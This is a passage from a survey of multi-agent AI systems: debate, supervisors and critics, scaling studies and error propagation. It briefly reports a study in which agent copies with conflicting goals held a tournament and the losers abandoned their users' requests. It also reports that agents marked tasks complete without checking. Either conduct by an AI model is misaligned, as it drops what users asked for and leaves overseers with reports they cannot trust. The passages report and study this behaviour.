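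Giving one model several personas is a poor substitute for using several models. When Ferreira and colleagues assigned each agent a distinct persona, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, average accuracy over the four tasks with fixed answers fell from 84.4 to 81.9 percent. Accuracy was even lower with three nearly identical personas, so the harm came from having personas, not from their variety.

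The strongest model alone is often hard to beat. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), a stronger model's answers could override a weaker model's vote. This combination used more computation but scored lower than voting over eight answers from the stronger model. *SLMJury* (2026) had small models judge whether answers were right. The best judge scored 89.55 percent alone, and the best panel of three scored only 89.61 percent by voting. Every debate scored between 0.69 and 3.29 percent below its own strongest member. The best judges shared most of their errors, so a panel could correct few of them.

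Different models may also be more alike than they seem. Li and colleagues found that mixed teams of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters only occasionally beat the best team made of copies of one model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reduced the correlation between errors by pairing a Llama model with a Qwen model, but voting accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. Wunderlich and colleagues mixed model sizes within one family. Replacing two of five large Llamas with small ones cut mixture-of-agents' score from 71.4 to 67.5 percent, below the 70.1 percent it reached with only three large Llamas and fewer layers.

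Two positive results contrast with these. *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) compared a team of different models with copies of the best one, using the same multi-round procedure, and reports that the mixed team did better. Because this comparison controls for the number of attempts, it is more persuasive than a comparison with a single answer, but it does not show whether the models needed to exchange messages.

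The second comes from chemistry, where programs convert drawings of molecules into text that a computer can use. *Debate, Not Voting* (2026) used three such programs that had similar ability but often disagreed. The best one was right 46.0 percent of the time, and a vote among the three raised this to 52.7 percent. A debate over their outputs, conducted by Claude Opus 4.8, added another 9.2 points, which matches the score from always picking a correct output when one exists. But Opus is far more powerful than the three programs, so the comparison does not hold computation equal, and the gain may come from Opus's ability rather than the debate. The test does show that voting can leave many correct answers unused when the voters are weak and varied.

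### Evidence split among the agents

Debate has a clearer purpose when each agent knows something the others don't. Suppose three agents each see one coin flip, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. One agent, or even two together, can only guess, but all three could work out the answer by sharing what they saw. Voting wouldn't help, because each vote would be a guess. In the tests described so far, by contrast, the agents all received the same question, so their messages could add computation but no new facts.

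Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with an artificial task in which five copies of Llama-3.1-8B had to choose among four candidates. All five copies saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate. Six other criteria favoured the right one, but each copy saw only two of these. The figures are for 200 questions.

| Method | Correct (percent) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among five agents with partial evidence | 7.7 | 3,965 |
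| Debate among agents with partial evidence | 18.2 | 23,604 |
| Debate with messages about other questions | 24.8 | 34,819 |
| One model with all the evidence | 92.5 | 777 |

Debate's advantage over voting did not come from using more tokens, since a vote over 30 answers used nearly the same number and scored only 1.0 percent. The agents' shared evidence favored the wrong candidate, so adding votes only made that choice more certain.

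However, debate also scored below the 25 percent expected from picking a candidate at random. The irrelevant messages probably raised the score to 24.8 percent by distracting agents from the wrong candidate, since that is about what guessing would give. So debate's lead over the vote is not good evidence that the agents combined their clues. The single model's result with all the evidence shows that the reasoning itself was easy, and that model used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

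The agents failed mainly because they did not share what they knew. Every agent mentioned all of its private clues in only 6 percent of cases. Most agents started with the wrong candidate and rarely gave it up when their peers agreed. In a smaller test of 50 questions, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters solved all of them when it had the full evidence and none when the evidence was split. It wrote 94 percent of its text as private thinking, which the other agents could not read.

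A better protocol might fix this, for example by making every agent list its evidence before any of them proposes an answer. Stronger models might also share more without such a rule. Even so, when one model can read all the evidence, the obvious first choice is to give it everything. Splitting the evidence among agents makes sense only when it doesn't fit in one context window, some of it has to stay private, or one model can't make good use of it all.

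Tran and Kiela found some support for the last of these cases, though with a different kind of team. A planner broke each question into steps, and a series of agents solved them in order. The researchers then hid some of the tokens in the text that Qwen3-30B had to read, or replaced them with random ones. The single model did better than the team when 30 percent of the tokens were damaged, but the team did better at 70 percent. Neither deleting tokens nor adding irrelevant sentences gave the team a lasting lead. When most of the tokens were hidden or replaced, working through the question in separate steps may have helped the agents keep to the parts that were still intact.

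## How does a supervisor divide and check the work of other agents?

Dividing a task among workers lets a team read more than fits in one context window and work on several parts at once. It also makes errors harder to catch, because the supervisor usually sees only a short report on each part and not the evidence behind it. Developers try to compensate by writing more precise instructions, adding separate critics, or letting only one agent make decisions that affect the whole task.

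### One run, step by step

Suppose a user asks which of the five companies from the earlier example changed chief executive during the year, and also wants the name of each new one. A typical run goes like this:

1. The supervisor reads the request and settles anything it leaves open. It decides that a change counts from the new chief executive's first day in the job.
2. It writes a plan, with one worker per company and then a comparison of the five reports.
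3. It briefs each worker, giving the definition, the kinds of source to prefer and the form the answer should take.
4. The workers search, read and report back, each in its own context window.
5. The supervisor looks for gaps and conflicts. The third worker has found nothing, and the fifth reports a change "in December" without saying whether that was the announcement or the first day.
6. It reassigns the unfinished work. A new worker searches the third company's annual report and finds no change, and another finds that the fifth company's new chief executive started in January.
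7. It writes the answer, naming the new chief executives of the second and fourth companies.

The supervisor could easily spot the missing report and the vague date because both problems were visible in what it received. An answer that is wrong but looks complete is much harder to catch. Suppose the fourth company did change its chief executive in May, but the worker assigned to it found a press release from the same month about the new chief executive of the company's European subsidiary. The worker reports a change in May and names the subsidiary's chief executive. The date is right, the name is plausible and no other worker has looked at the fourth company.

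There are several points at which the error could come to light:

| Step | What would prevent or expose the wrong name |
|---|---|
| Briefing | A definition that specifies the head of the whole company, not of a subsidiary |
| Searching | The press release, if the worker reads the job title carefully |
| Comparing reports | The sentence that supports the name, quoted in the report with the full job title |
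| Reassigning | The answer of a second worker who has not seen the first one's report |
| Writing the answer | The press release, if the supervisor or another agent opens it again |

Asking for a quotation takes the least extra work of these checks, since it adds one sentence to each report. The words "chief executive, Europe" would be enough to show the supervisor the problem. But the check works only if the worker quotes the sentence that reveals the problem.

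Assigning a second worker to each company is a stronger check but doubles the research work. If every worker is independently right 95 percent of the time, both workers on a company are wrong only 0.25 percent of the time. If the supervisor also settles every disagreement correctly, it gets all five companies right 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent when each company has one worker. The real gain would be smaller, because two copies of one model running similar searches may well find the same press release and misread it the same way.

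### The price of separate contexts and parallel work

If each of the five workers reads 40,000 tokens and returns a 1,500-token report, the supervisor reads 7,500 tokens instead of 200,000. The workers' context windows are also less cluttered. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a guide to its programming tool, explains that each subagent starts without the main conversation's history.

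Working in parallel saves time. If four of the searches take three minutes each and the fifth takes eight, a single agent needs 20 minutes, while five workers finish in eight. Anthropic reports that running subagents and their searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90 percent on complex questions.

When agents have separate contexts, every handoff between them is a summary that loses detail. In the example, each report leaves out more than 95 percent of what the worker read, including the line that identified the subsidiary. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger in a single agent that compresses its own history to save space. The agent gets no warning of an error in the summary, bases later reasoning on it, and can't recover the correct information once the original text is gone.

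Anthropic suggests that workers save long results as files and send the supervisor references to them, so that the material does not change slightly each time an agent restates it. This helps most with code and data, which the supervisor would otherwise have to copy. It helps less with the wrong name, because the supervisor has no particular reason to open the file behind a report that looks fine.

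The price of parallel work is that workers can't see each other's decisions, such as whether to count interim chief executives.

### Cognition's objection and the reply

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) argued that this second problem is a reason not to split work at all. Yan works at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In Yan's example, a supervisor has to recreate Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. It asks one worker for the background and another for the bird. The first mistakenly draws a Super Mario Bros. background, and the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original.

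Copying the user's request to both workers would not be enough, because its meaning may depend on a long conversation or on what the supervisor learned while planning. Yan therefore recommends sharing the full record of what earlier agents did. Even with that record, the workers can still conflict, because "actions carry implicit decisions", as Yan puts it. Two workers starting at the same time would each choose a visual style without seeing the other's choice, and the bird might not match the background.

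Yan's alternative was a single agent that does everything in sequence. For tasks too long for one context window, a second model would compress the history into its key events and decisions. Working in sequence avoids conflicts between simultaneous choices, but long tasks still depend on summaries, and Yan admits that the compression is hard to get right.

The next day Anthropic published its account of a multi-agent research system, in which it agreed with much of this. It advised against splitting tasks in which the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, and said this includes most coding. Its argument for splitting was based on research tasks, where workers mostly gather information and what one worker reads does not change what another will find.

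That is a good reply to the Flappy Bird example, but research also involves implicit decisions, such as which date to use for a change of chief executive. A supervisor can often settle these in one sentence of the brief. Visual style and code structure are much harder to specify in advance.

By April 2026 Cognition was using multiple agents itself. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that these systems work best when many agents contribute advice or information but only one makes changes. Devin can also act as a manager that splits a large job among child copies, but making this reliable took a lot of work. Managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they barely knew, and wrongly assumed that the children had the same information they did. The children did not report discoveries back for the rest of the team to use unless the developers made a special effort to get them to. Yan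 attributes this to a lack of practice during training.

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that training would replace elaborate prompts as the basis of such teams. Newer models do seem to coordinate better. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, gave several copies of Claude Mythos 5 conflicting goals for one shared codebase. The agents settled the conflict by holding a tournament to see whose version performed best, and the losers abandoned what their users had asked for. A supervisor would need to know this before accepting the result.

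### Magentic-One's two ledgers

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft system whose supervisor, the Orchestrator, keeps detailed written records. It directs four agents: WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads documents, Coder writes programs and ComputerTerminal runs them. ComputerTerminal is an ordinary program with no language model.

This design divides the work by tool rather than by topic. The Orchestrator also calls the agents one at a time (*Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, 2025), so WebSurfer would look up all five companies one after another. This prevents agents from making conflicting decisions simultaneously, but it takes longer than working in parallel.

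The Orchestrator begins the first record, the task ledger, by listing the facts it has, the facts to look up, the facts to work out and its educated guesses. If the model recalls a name for the fourth company's chief executive from its training, the Orchestrator lists that name as a guess so that the other agents don't rely on it. It then adds a step-by-step plan based on short descriptions of what each agent can do.

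The second record is the progress ledger. Before each action, the Orchestrator answers five questions:

- Is the request complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do?

The Orchestrator also counts how often the team repeats itself or fails to make progress. Work continues while the count is 2 or below, to give the agents a chance to recover from small problems. When the count exceeds 2, the Orchestrator stops, reviews what went wrong and what it has learned, and writes a new plan. All the agents then clear their context windows to remove the failed attempts, and start again from the updated ledger.

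These questions help the Orchestrator notice that a team is stuck, but they don't test whether a finding is true. If the team has found the wrong name, the Orchestrator could correctly answer that the team is making progress and not repeating itself, then wrongly conclude that the request is complete. If it has entered the name in the ledger as a verified fact, the name also remains there after the next clearing. But the Orchestrator reviews the full transcript before it answers, which gives it one more chance to notice the subsidiary.

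This seems to be a real weakness. Fourney and colleagues had GPT-4o identify the causes of errors and inefficiency in the system's logs. The most common problem was persisting with actions that didn't work, and the second most common was insufficient verification, which included marking tasks as complete without checking the data.

Magentic-One correctly answered 38 percent of the questions on GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, files and other tools. That was close to the scores of the best systems in late 2024, while people scored 92 percent. When the researchers replaced the Orchestrator with a simple version that only chose which agent should go next, performance fell by 31 percent. The simple version had no ledgers, plan, loop detection or way to give instructions, so the drop shows the value of supervision as a whole, not of the ledgers alone. Most tasks took dozens of model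 calls, and a single task could cost several dollars and take tens of minutes.

Later systems also keep a written record. *Magentic-UI* (2025) uses a progress ledger and asks the user to approve any new plan, so a person can correct a bad definition early. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, records an identifier, a description, an owner and a status for each task. Software checks that every unfinished task has an owner, and the fixed fields make it harder for an agent to claim progress in vague language. Such a record shows who is responsible for a result but doesn't establish that the result is right.

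### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's system, from June 2025, follows the seven steps above more closely. The lead agent saves its plan outside its context window, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It usually starts three to five subagents at once, waits for all of them to finish, and then decides whether to write the report or start more subagents.

In early versions, the lead agent gave subagents briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of chips for cars while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic concluded that each brief needs an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on what the subagent should cover.

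The lead agent also misjudged how many subagents it needed, and sometimes created 50 for a simple question. Anthropic added rules to the agent's prompt saying that finding a simple fact needs one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison may need two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may need more than ten subagents.

The lead agent can't redirect subagents once they are running. If the subagent researching the second company finds an article saying that the fifth company's new chief executive starts in January, it can't pass this on to the subagent researching the fifth company. One slow subagent also delays the whole team. Anthropic accepted these limits because results are harder to keep consistent when agents can send updates at any time.

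After the research, a separate citation agent goes through the report and finds the passage that supports each claim. This gives the system another chance to catch the wrong name, since the agent has to return to the press release. But the agent's job is to place citations, and Anthropic doesn't say it can reject a claim. The press release does call the person a chief executive, so the agent might simply cite it.

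People discovered some errors only when they tested the system. For example, early agents preferred content farms, which are sites written to rank well in search engines, to better sources such as academic papers. A lead agent reading short summaries would have had trouble noticing this, because a claim from a poor source can look the same as one from a good source.

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2 percent better than Opus 4 alone. Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores, and the team probably used far more tokens. In Anthropic's data, single agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, while multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, nearly four times the single-agent figure.

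Anthropic says such teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use accounted for 80 percent of the variation in performance. The 90.2 percent gain is therefore good evidence that a team can use a large token budget on broad questions, but it does little to show that dividing the work is better than giving one agent the same budget. Anthropic still uses this design for research, but its *Building agents* (2026) advises many companies to move work from subagents back into one main agent.

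### Where the checking can sit

Checking at the supervisor takes the least extra work, and the supervisor is the only agent that receives all the reports. It can notice that a company is missing or that two workers used different definitions, which a critic assigned to one report can't do. But it sees only summaries, and it is judging the results of its own plan. Some supervisors also delegate too little. Zhu and colleagues describe systems in which the supervisor does most of the reasoning itself, which leaves few independent results to compare. They propose having a model write out the subtasks and their dependencies, and a fixed program carry out that plan.

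A separate critic can examine the evidence directly. Cognition uses a review agent to check the code Devin writes, and Yan reports that it finds an average of two bugs in each proposed set of changes. About 58 percent of these bugs are severe, such as logic errors and security holes. The review works best when the reviewer knows nothing about the earlier session. Yan says this is because the coding agent's context is full of hours of instructions and failed attempts, while the reviewer can concentrate on the code. A reviewer that hasn't seen the user's instructions may also question a mistake in them.

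This seems to conflict with Vijayaraghavan and colleagues' view that self-review shares the blind spots of the original reasoning, but both can be partly right. A fresh context can remove errors caused by what the first agent had read or committed to, but not errors that come from the model's training. The wrong name is probably the first kind of error, so a reviewer given only the press release and the question "Does this show who runs the fourth company?" would have a good chance of noticing the subsidiary.

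Yan's figures come from a company that sells the product, and they leave out missed bugs and false alarms. Devin also decides which of the reviewer's findings to act on, using its context about what the user wants. That prevents pointless changes, but it also means Devin, which wrote the code, can dismiss a correct objection.

In Vijayaraghavan and colleagues' system for financial analysis, critics check work at fixed stages and can reject it. A planner first writes a plan and the criteria the results must meet, and the user approves both before work starts. Writers then produce code, a program runs it, and critics compare the results with the criteria. The critics and writers use models from different companies. If a critic rejects something, the writers try again under the same plan. After repeated failures, the system refers the question to the user.

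In one session, the system had to match nine invoices from three suppliers against a company's expenses. The code critic found that the extracted data lacked invoice numbers for one supplier, dates for another and dollar totals for the third. Without the check, the system would have produced tables with blanks in important columns, and the next step would have run without an error message. The first supplier's invoices took four attempts, and those of the other suppliers took two each.

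The researchers report these outcomes for 522 sessions with real users:

| Outcome | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Critics accepted the first attempt, and so did the user | 130 |
| Accepted after the code critic had asked for changes | 337 |
| Accepted after the chart critic had asked for changes | 7 |
| Accepted after the final output critic had asked for changes | 7 |
| User rejected the result | 41 |

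The researchers describe this as a 92.1 percent success rate, but it measures whether users accepted the results, and users may have accepted some wrong ones. A critic's rejection also doesn't necessarily represent a real error, because the researchers could not measure how often critics rejected good work. The code critic's large share includes syntax errors and misused software interfaces, many of which a single agent that ran its own code would probably have found too.

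A small experiment compared the system's team of agents with a single agent on one task that had a known answer, a 40-dollar discrepancy between invoices and expenses. The team found it in 18 of 20 attempts and the single agent in 6 of 10. The single agent was equally confident every time, and when the researchers asked it to verify five correct answers, it changed three of them to wrong ones. These results suggest that the team is more reliable, but there are too few trials to rule out chance. The team also took 4.2 minutes, compared with one or two for the single agent, and the researchers did not test another way to use the extra time, such as a vote over several single-agent attempts. All their evidence comes from finance.

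The checks were expensive. In the 392 sessions that didn't pass cleanly, retries used 38.6 percent of the credits customers paid, adding about 63 percent to the cost of the first attempts. The 109 difficult sessions that took six or more extra rounds used 68 percent of the retry credits.

The main advantage of a fixed stage is that the check happens even when nothing looks wrong. A supervisor that investigates only suspicious reports would accept the wrong name, while a rule that a critic must match every name to a job title in the source would probably catch it. The disadvantages are that the system runs the same check on the easy companies, and that the criteria cover only problems the planner thought of. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues say that the 41 results users rejected involved unclear requests, matters of taste or unusual cases that needed information the critics didn't have. They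 consider this a practical limit for automated checking, though evidence from one system in one field can't establish that.

Early checks can also save work. If a critic or the user questions the definition of "changed chief executive" in the plan, the fix takes one sentence, but if the problem is found in the final answer, several workers may have to search again. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues' system passes only approved results to the coordinating agent, without the history of failed attempts. This keeps the coordinator's context short, but it also hides whether a result passed at once or needed six retries and might deserve another check.

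## When does a supervised team beat a single agent, and how does it fail?

A supervised team is most likely to beat a single agent when the single agent often fails at the task and the task splits into independent parts. When each step depends on the one before, a team usually does worse. Some of a team's gains come from doing more work, or from checks that a single agent could have made. Teams recover well from obvious faults, such as a tool that returns an error, but they tend to miss plausible mistakes that one agent passes to the next.

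### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the same tasks with one agent and with four kinds of team. An expanded version from 2026 covers six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5. An agent here is a model that uses tools in a loop. These were the five designs:

- Single: one agent does everything.
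- Independent: three agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Centralised: a supervisor directs three workers over as many as five rounds and combines their results.
- Decentralised: three agents debate for three rounds.
- Hybrid: a supervisor directs workers that can also send each other some messages.

Every design used the same tools and task prompts. Kim and colleagues also report giving every design the same computing budget, but their other figures don't fit this. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the workers in a centralised team could take up to 45 between them (three workers, three steps each, five rounds). The centralised team succeeded about as often as the single agent but had fewer than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so it must have used roughly three times as many tokens. This extra computation may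 account for some of the team's gains, though it didn't prevent the losses.

The table gives the average share of tasks completed, in percent. "Supervised" is the centralised design.

| Task | One agent | Independent | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57 | 17 | 28 |
| Office work with 16 tools (WorkBench) | 63 | 56 | 62 |
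| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Fixing software issues (SWE-bench Verified) | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34 | 35 | 28 |

The last two rows cover only 20 tasks each, so small differences there mean little. Averaged over the four larger benchmarks, the supervised team completed 46.3 percent of tasks, compared with 46.6 percent for the single agent. The averages are close because a large gain in finance offset a large loss in Minecraft.

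The finance questions divide naturally into separate research tasks. In one example, one worker looked at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at operations, and the supervisor combined their findings. A single agent worked through the sources one at a time and didn't search widely enough.

But the independent team, which had no supervisor and no messages between agents, scored 55 percent on these questions, a gain of 20 points compared with the supervised team's 28. Most of the supervised team's improvement therefore seems to come from having three agents search, and perhaps 8 points from supervision. The study didn't test one agent making several attempts with a program taking a vote, so it can't show whether a team was the best way to use the extra computation. Tran and Kiela, who did limit every system to the same number of thinking tokens, found that a single model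 usually did better.

The Minecraft tasks are short and sequential. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A supervised team assigned one worker to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs didn't need separate workers, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent can see the inventory. The team used its budget on messages about a task that needed three actions. Part of this loss comes from the supervisor's bad decision to divide the work, and a supervisor that could do a short task itself might avoid it.

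The debating team sometimes outscored the supervised team, by 34.7 percent to 31.9 percent on web research and by 66.4 percent to 62.1 percent on office work.

Kim and colleagues also tested teams that mixed strong and weak models on the web research task. In all three model families, a weak supervisor with strong workers beat a strong supervisor with weak workers, by 2 to 5 points. Each gap could be due to chance, but their consistent direction is a reason to doubt the common arrangement, used in Anthropic's research system, in which the best model leads and cheaper ones do the reading.

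Larger teams need disproportionately more conversation. Kim and colleagues fitted this formula to the average number of turns that n agents took:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

By this formula, a team of three takes about 24 turns and a team of six about 69, so doubling the team nearly triples the number of turns. With a fixed budget, each agent can then do less reasoning. In tests with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while supervised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro improved little beyond five.

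### The 45 percent threshold

Kim and colleagues propose a rule for when to use a team: once a single agent completes more than about 45 percent of the tasks, adding agents stops helping. The rule comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. In it, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × s

where s is the single agent's accuracy, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero when s is 0.17, which corresponds to about 45 percent.

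We should expect some threshold, as with any review step. By the formula a/(a + b), a threshold of 45 percent would mean that switching to a team turns right answers wrong at about 1.2 times the rate at which it corrects wrong ones.

Kim and colleagues checked the rule on the two software benchmarks, where it held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. They also tested three newer models on web research. GPT-5.2 scored 45 percent alone and 48 percent with its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36 to 50 percent and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34 to 48 percent. The two models that scored lower alone gained more. These gains are somewhat inflated because each comes from the best of four team designs, chosen after the results were known.

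The 45 percent threshold is much less certain than it looks. The 0.040 in the formula has a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.16, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45 percent. The evidence for the 0.236 also weakens when the analysis accounts for all the data coming from only six benchmarks (the p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105). Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding, but the result that holds up under this check is that all designs score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher.

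In the table of results, single agents scored below 45 percent on three benchmarks. The supervised team scored 28 points higher on one of these, the same on another and 6 points lower on the third. These results suggest that a team can improve on a low single-agent score, but whether it does depends on how well the task divides.

The regression also predicts which design will work best. It was correct for 87 percent of the combinations that the researchers had held back. For the three newer models, though, it always predicted the hybrid design, which never came first. It may be useful for models and tasks like those in the study, but it is unreliable for new ones.

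### What the error figures measure

In the study, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid ones and 4.4 for centralised ones. The 17.2 figure doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because single agents already failed 53 percent of the time and no team could fail even twice as often.

The amplification factor is an estimate, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. This makes the figure for independent teams hard to interpret, because their agents don't coordinate and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures among them. The factor also didn't help predict success once the regression included the other features. It is therefore weak evidence that a supervisor stops errors from spreading.

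A second measure divides a team's failure rate by a single agent's. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. Calculated from their average success rates, it is 1.18 for independent teams and almost exactly 1 for centralised ones, so a supervisor seems to offset the extra failures caused by splitting the work but not to improve on a single agent.

The third measure, the rate of factual errors in the agents' work, gives the best evidence that checking helps. On average, the three designs in which agents read each other's work made 22.7 percent fewer errors than a single agent. On the finance questions, where numbers are easy to compare, they made 31.4 percent fewer. Independent teams made 4.6 percent more errors than a single agent.

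Centralised teams were especially good at avoiding omissions, in which an agent ignores something it has already established. Their omission rate was 8.3 percent, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 percent for single agents. Outright contradictions also became less common. But letting workers message each other as well as the supervisor created a new source of errors. This hybrid design had a coordination failure rate of 12.4 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for the centralised one.

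Fewer factual errors did not lead to more completed tasks on average. A team can get its facts right and still run out of steps, or divide a job that one agent should have done.

### What a single agent can do for itself

A more recent paper, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026), compared the scores of a single agent and a main agent that delegates to parallel subagents, at equal time and at equal cost. The agents had to build a whole program from a specification and were scored on the share of hidden tests it passed. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised that share by only 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost of a single agent.

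The gain was larger on hard tasks. One reason, Zhang found, was that single agents stopped checking their work too early. Some tasks came with a working copy of the finished program, which agents could run to see how the program should behave. A one-sentence instruction to try this copy first gave a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent most of the subagents' advantage at a fraction of the cost. The subagents' advantage was smaller with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol because single agents checked more of their own work.

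Another reason was the clutter that builds up in a long conversation. In every comparison of extended runs, a single agent that periodically restarted with an empty conversation made faster early progress than one that carried on. A subagent gets the same benefit automatically. Third, teams wrote more files and shorter functions, closer to how the original programmers had organised the software.

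So two of the three advantages don't require a team. A developer can tell one agent to test its work and restart it when its conversation gets too long. A single agent with a plain prompt may therefore have been a weak baseline in earlier comparisons, including the one by Kim and colleagues. Zhang found similar patterns in a smaller test with Claude Opus 5.5, but all the tasks involved programming, where an agent can run its work and see whether it fails. Research and analysis often can't be checked this way.

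### Forty-five agents and a shared forum

In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, Anthropic tested whether agents that divide up work should also talk to each other, using a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. In the usual method, each agent works alone on a part of the code that the researchers assign to it. In the alternative, 45 agents with identical instructions shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent then decided which findings were new and valid.

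With Claude Mythos Preview, the forum team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million, and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3 per million. But the separate agents were told to concentrate on each project's core code, and about half of the team's findings were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

The team's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from choosing where to search. The experiment doesn't show how separate agents would have done if they had been given the same freedom. Communication may also have helped, since the team's agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The two methods had 12 findings in common, which is more than half of what the separate agents found, although Anthropic considers the overlap small enough to call the methods largely complementary.

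This search suits a team because one agent's mistake doesn't affect the others. Anthropic also asked teams of up to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game, where everyone's code has to work together. Some teams organised themselves, some got fixed roles and some had a chief executive that assigned the work. All three arrangements produced similarly bad games, so putting one agent in charge was not enough to make a team this large productive.

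How the agents shared code depended on the model. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 often changed the same files in conflicting ways and then abandoned the changes. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflict by not editing each other's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In an early version of the game test, 18 of 30 agents created a branch of the project with the same name. A supervisor can prevent such duplication by assigning the work.

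### How a mistake gets through a team

Cemri, Pan and colleagues at Berkeley, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), sorted the failures in more than 1,600 logs into 14 types. The types form three groups, and the question about five companies and their chief executives can illustrate each:

- Specification: the supervisor's brief never defines what counts as a change of chief executive.
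- Misalignment between agents: a worker learns something about another worker's company and doesn't pass it on.
- Verification: the supervisor accepts the name of a subsidiary's chief executive without opening the source.

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adds faults of five of these types to test whether a team can recover from them. As motivation, it cites a result from another paper, *Beyond the Strongest*. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, at least one agent in a team had the right answer 95.5 percent of the time, but the team gave that answer only 87.4 percent of the time.

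The team probably could not have recovered all of the missing 8 points, although Chen and colleagues describe them as recoverable correct answers. The questions have four options, so if three agents guessed independently, at least one would be right 58 percent of the time. A team can use a right answer only if it has some way to recognise it, so no real supervisor should be expected to reach the 95.5 percent ceiling.

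In their own tests, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of calculations in which each stage used the previous stage's result. They added one fault at a time and did 30 runs for each type of fault. They then repeated the test with the same calculations presented as a loan application passing through four roles. The figures are the percentage of runs that ended with the right answer.

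| Fault | Plain arithmetic | Loan application |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100 | 70 |
| The instructions are ambiguous | 30 | 40 |
| The context contains corrupted information | 0 | 0 |
| Two agents' outputs conflict | 0 | 0 |
| An agent acts too early | 0 | 0 |

When a tool failed, the agent could see the problem and did the calculation by hand. The last three faults produced no error message, and the wrong result passed through every later stage. Retrying didn't help, because the fault remained and the agent repeated the mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 showed nearly the same pattern.

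The zeros partly result from the design. In a chain of calculations, an early wrong number makes every later number wrong unless something reveals the error, and these agents had little to check against. Real tasks often contain clues to such errors, such as a job title in a press release. When Chen and colleagues added a repair step, most of its benefit came from access to a copy of the correct intermediate results, which a real team wouldn't have. A program that checks each stage can serve a similar purpose, as one did for the 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

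A mistake also does more harm when it reaches every agent. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, added false facts to HotpotQA questions and ran them through six kinds of team, built from three open Qwen models. When the false fact was in the material all the agents received, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

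The other agents usually outweighed or corrected isolated mistakes, but a mistake in the supervisor's brief is more serious because every worker receives it. If the brief wrongly defines a change of chief executive by the date of the announcement, all five workers will apply that rule and their reports will agree. An extra check on the brief may therefore be more useful than an extra check on any one report.

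A stronger model did not solve the problem. The largest Qwen model was the most accurate in every arrangement before the researchers added errors, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when all its agents received the false fact. The size of the drop also depended on the arrangement. With one of the smaller models, accuracy fell from 38 to 8 percent in a team where every agent could message every other, but only from 34 to 28 percent in a team that passed feedback back and forth.

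Yu and colleagues then tried to predict how far an error would spread. They measured how much each agent's output changed when its input changed, and combined these responses along the paths that messages take. Suppose a worker passes on 0.8 of an error in its input and the supervisor passes on 0.5 of an error in a report. The final answer then contains 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the original error. If the worker also messages a second worker, which passes on 0.6 of the error and reports to the same supervisor, this path adds 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24, for a total of 0.64. The full method uses matrices because one kind of error can turn into another.

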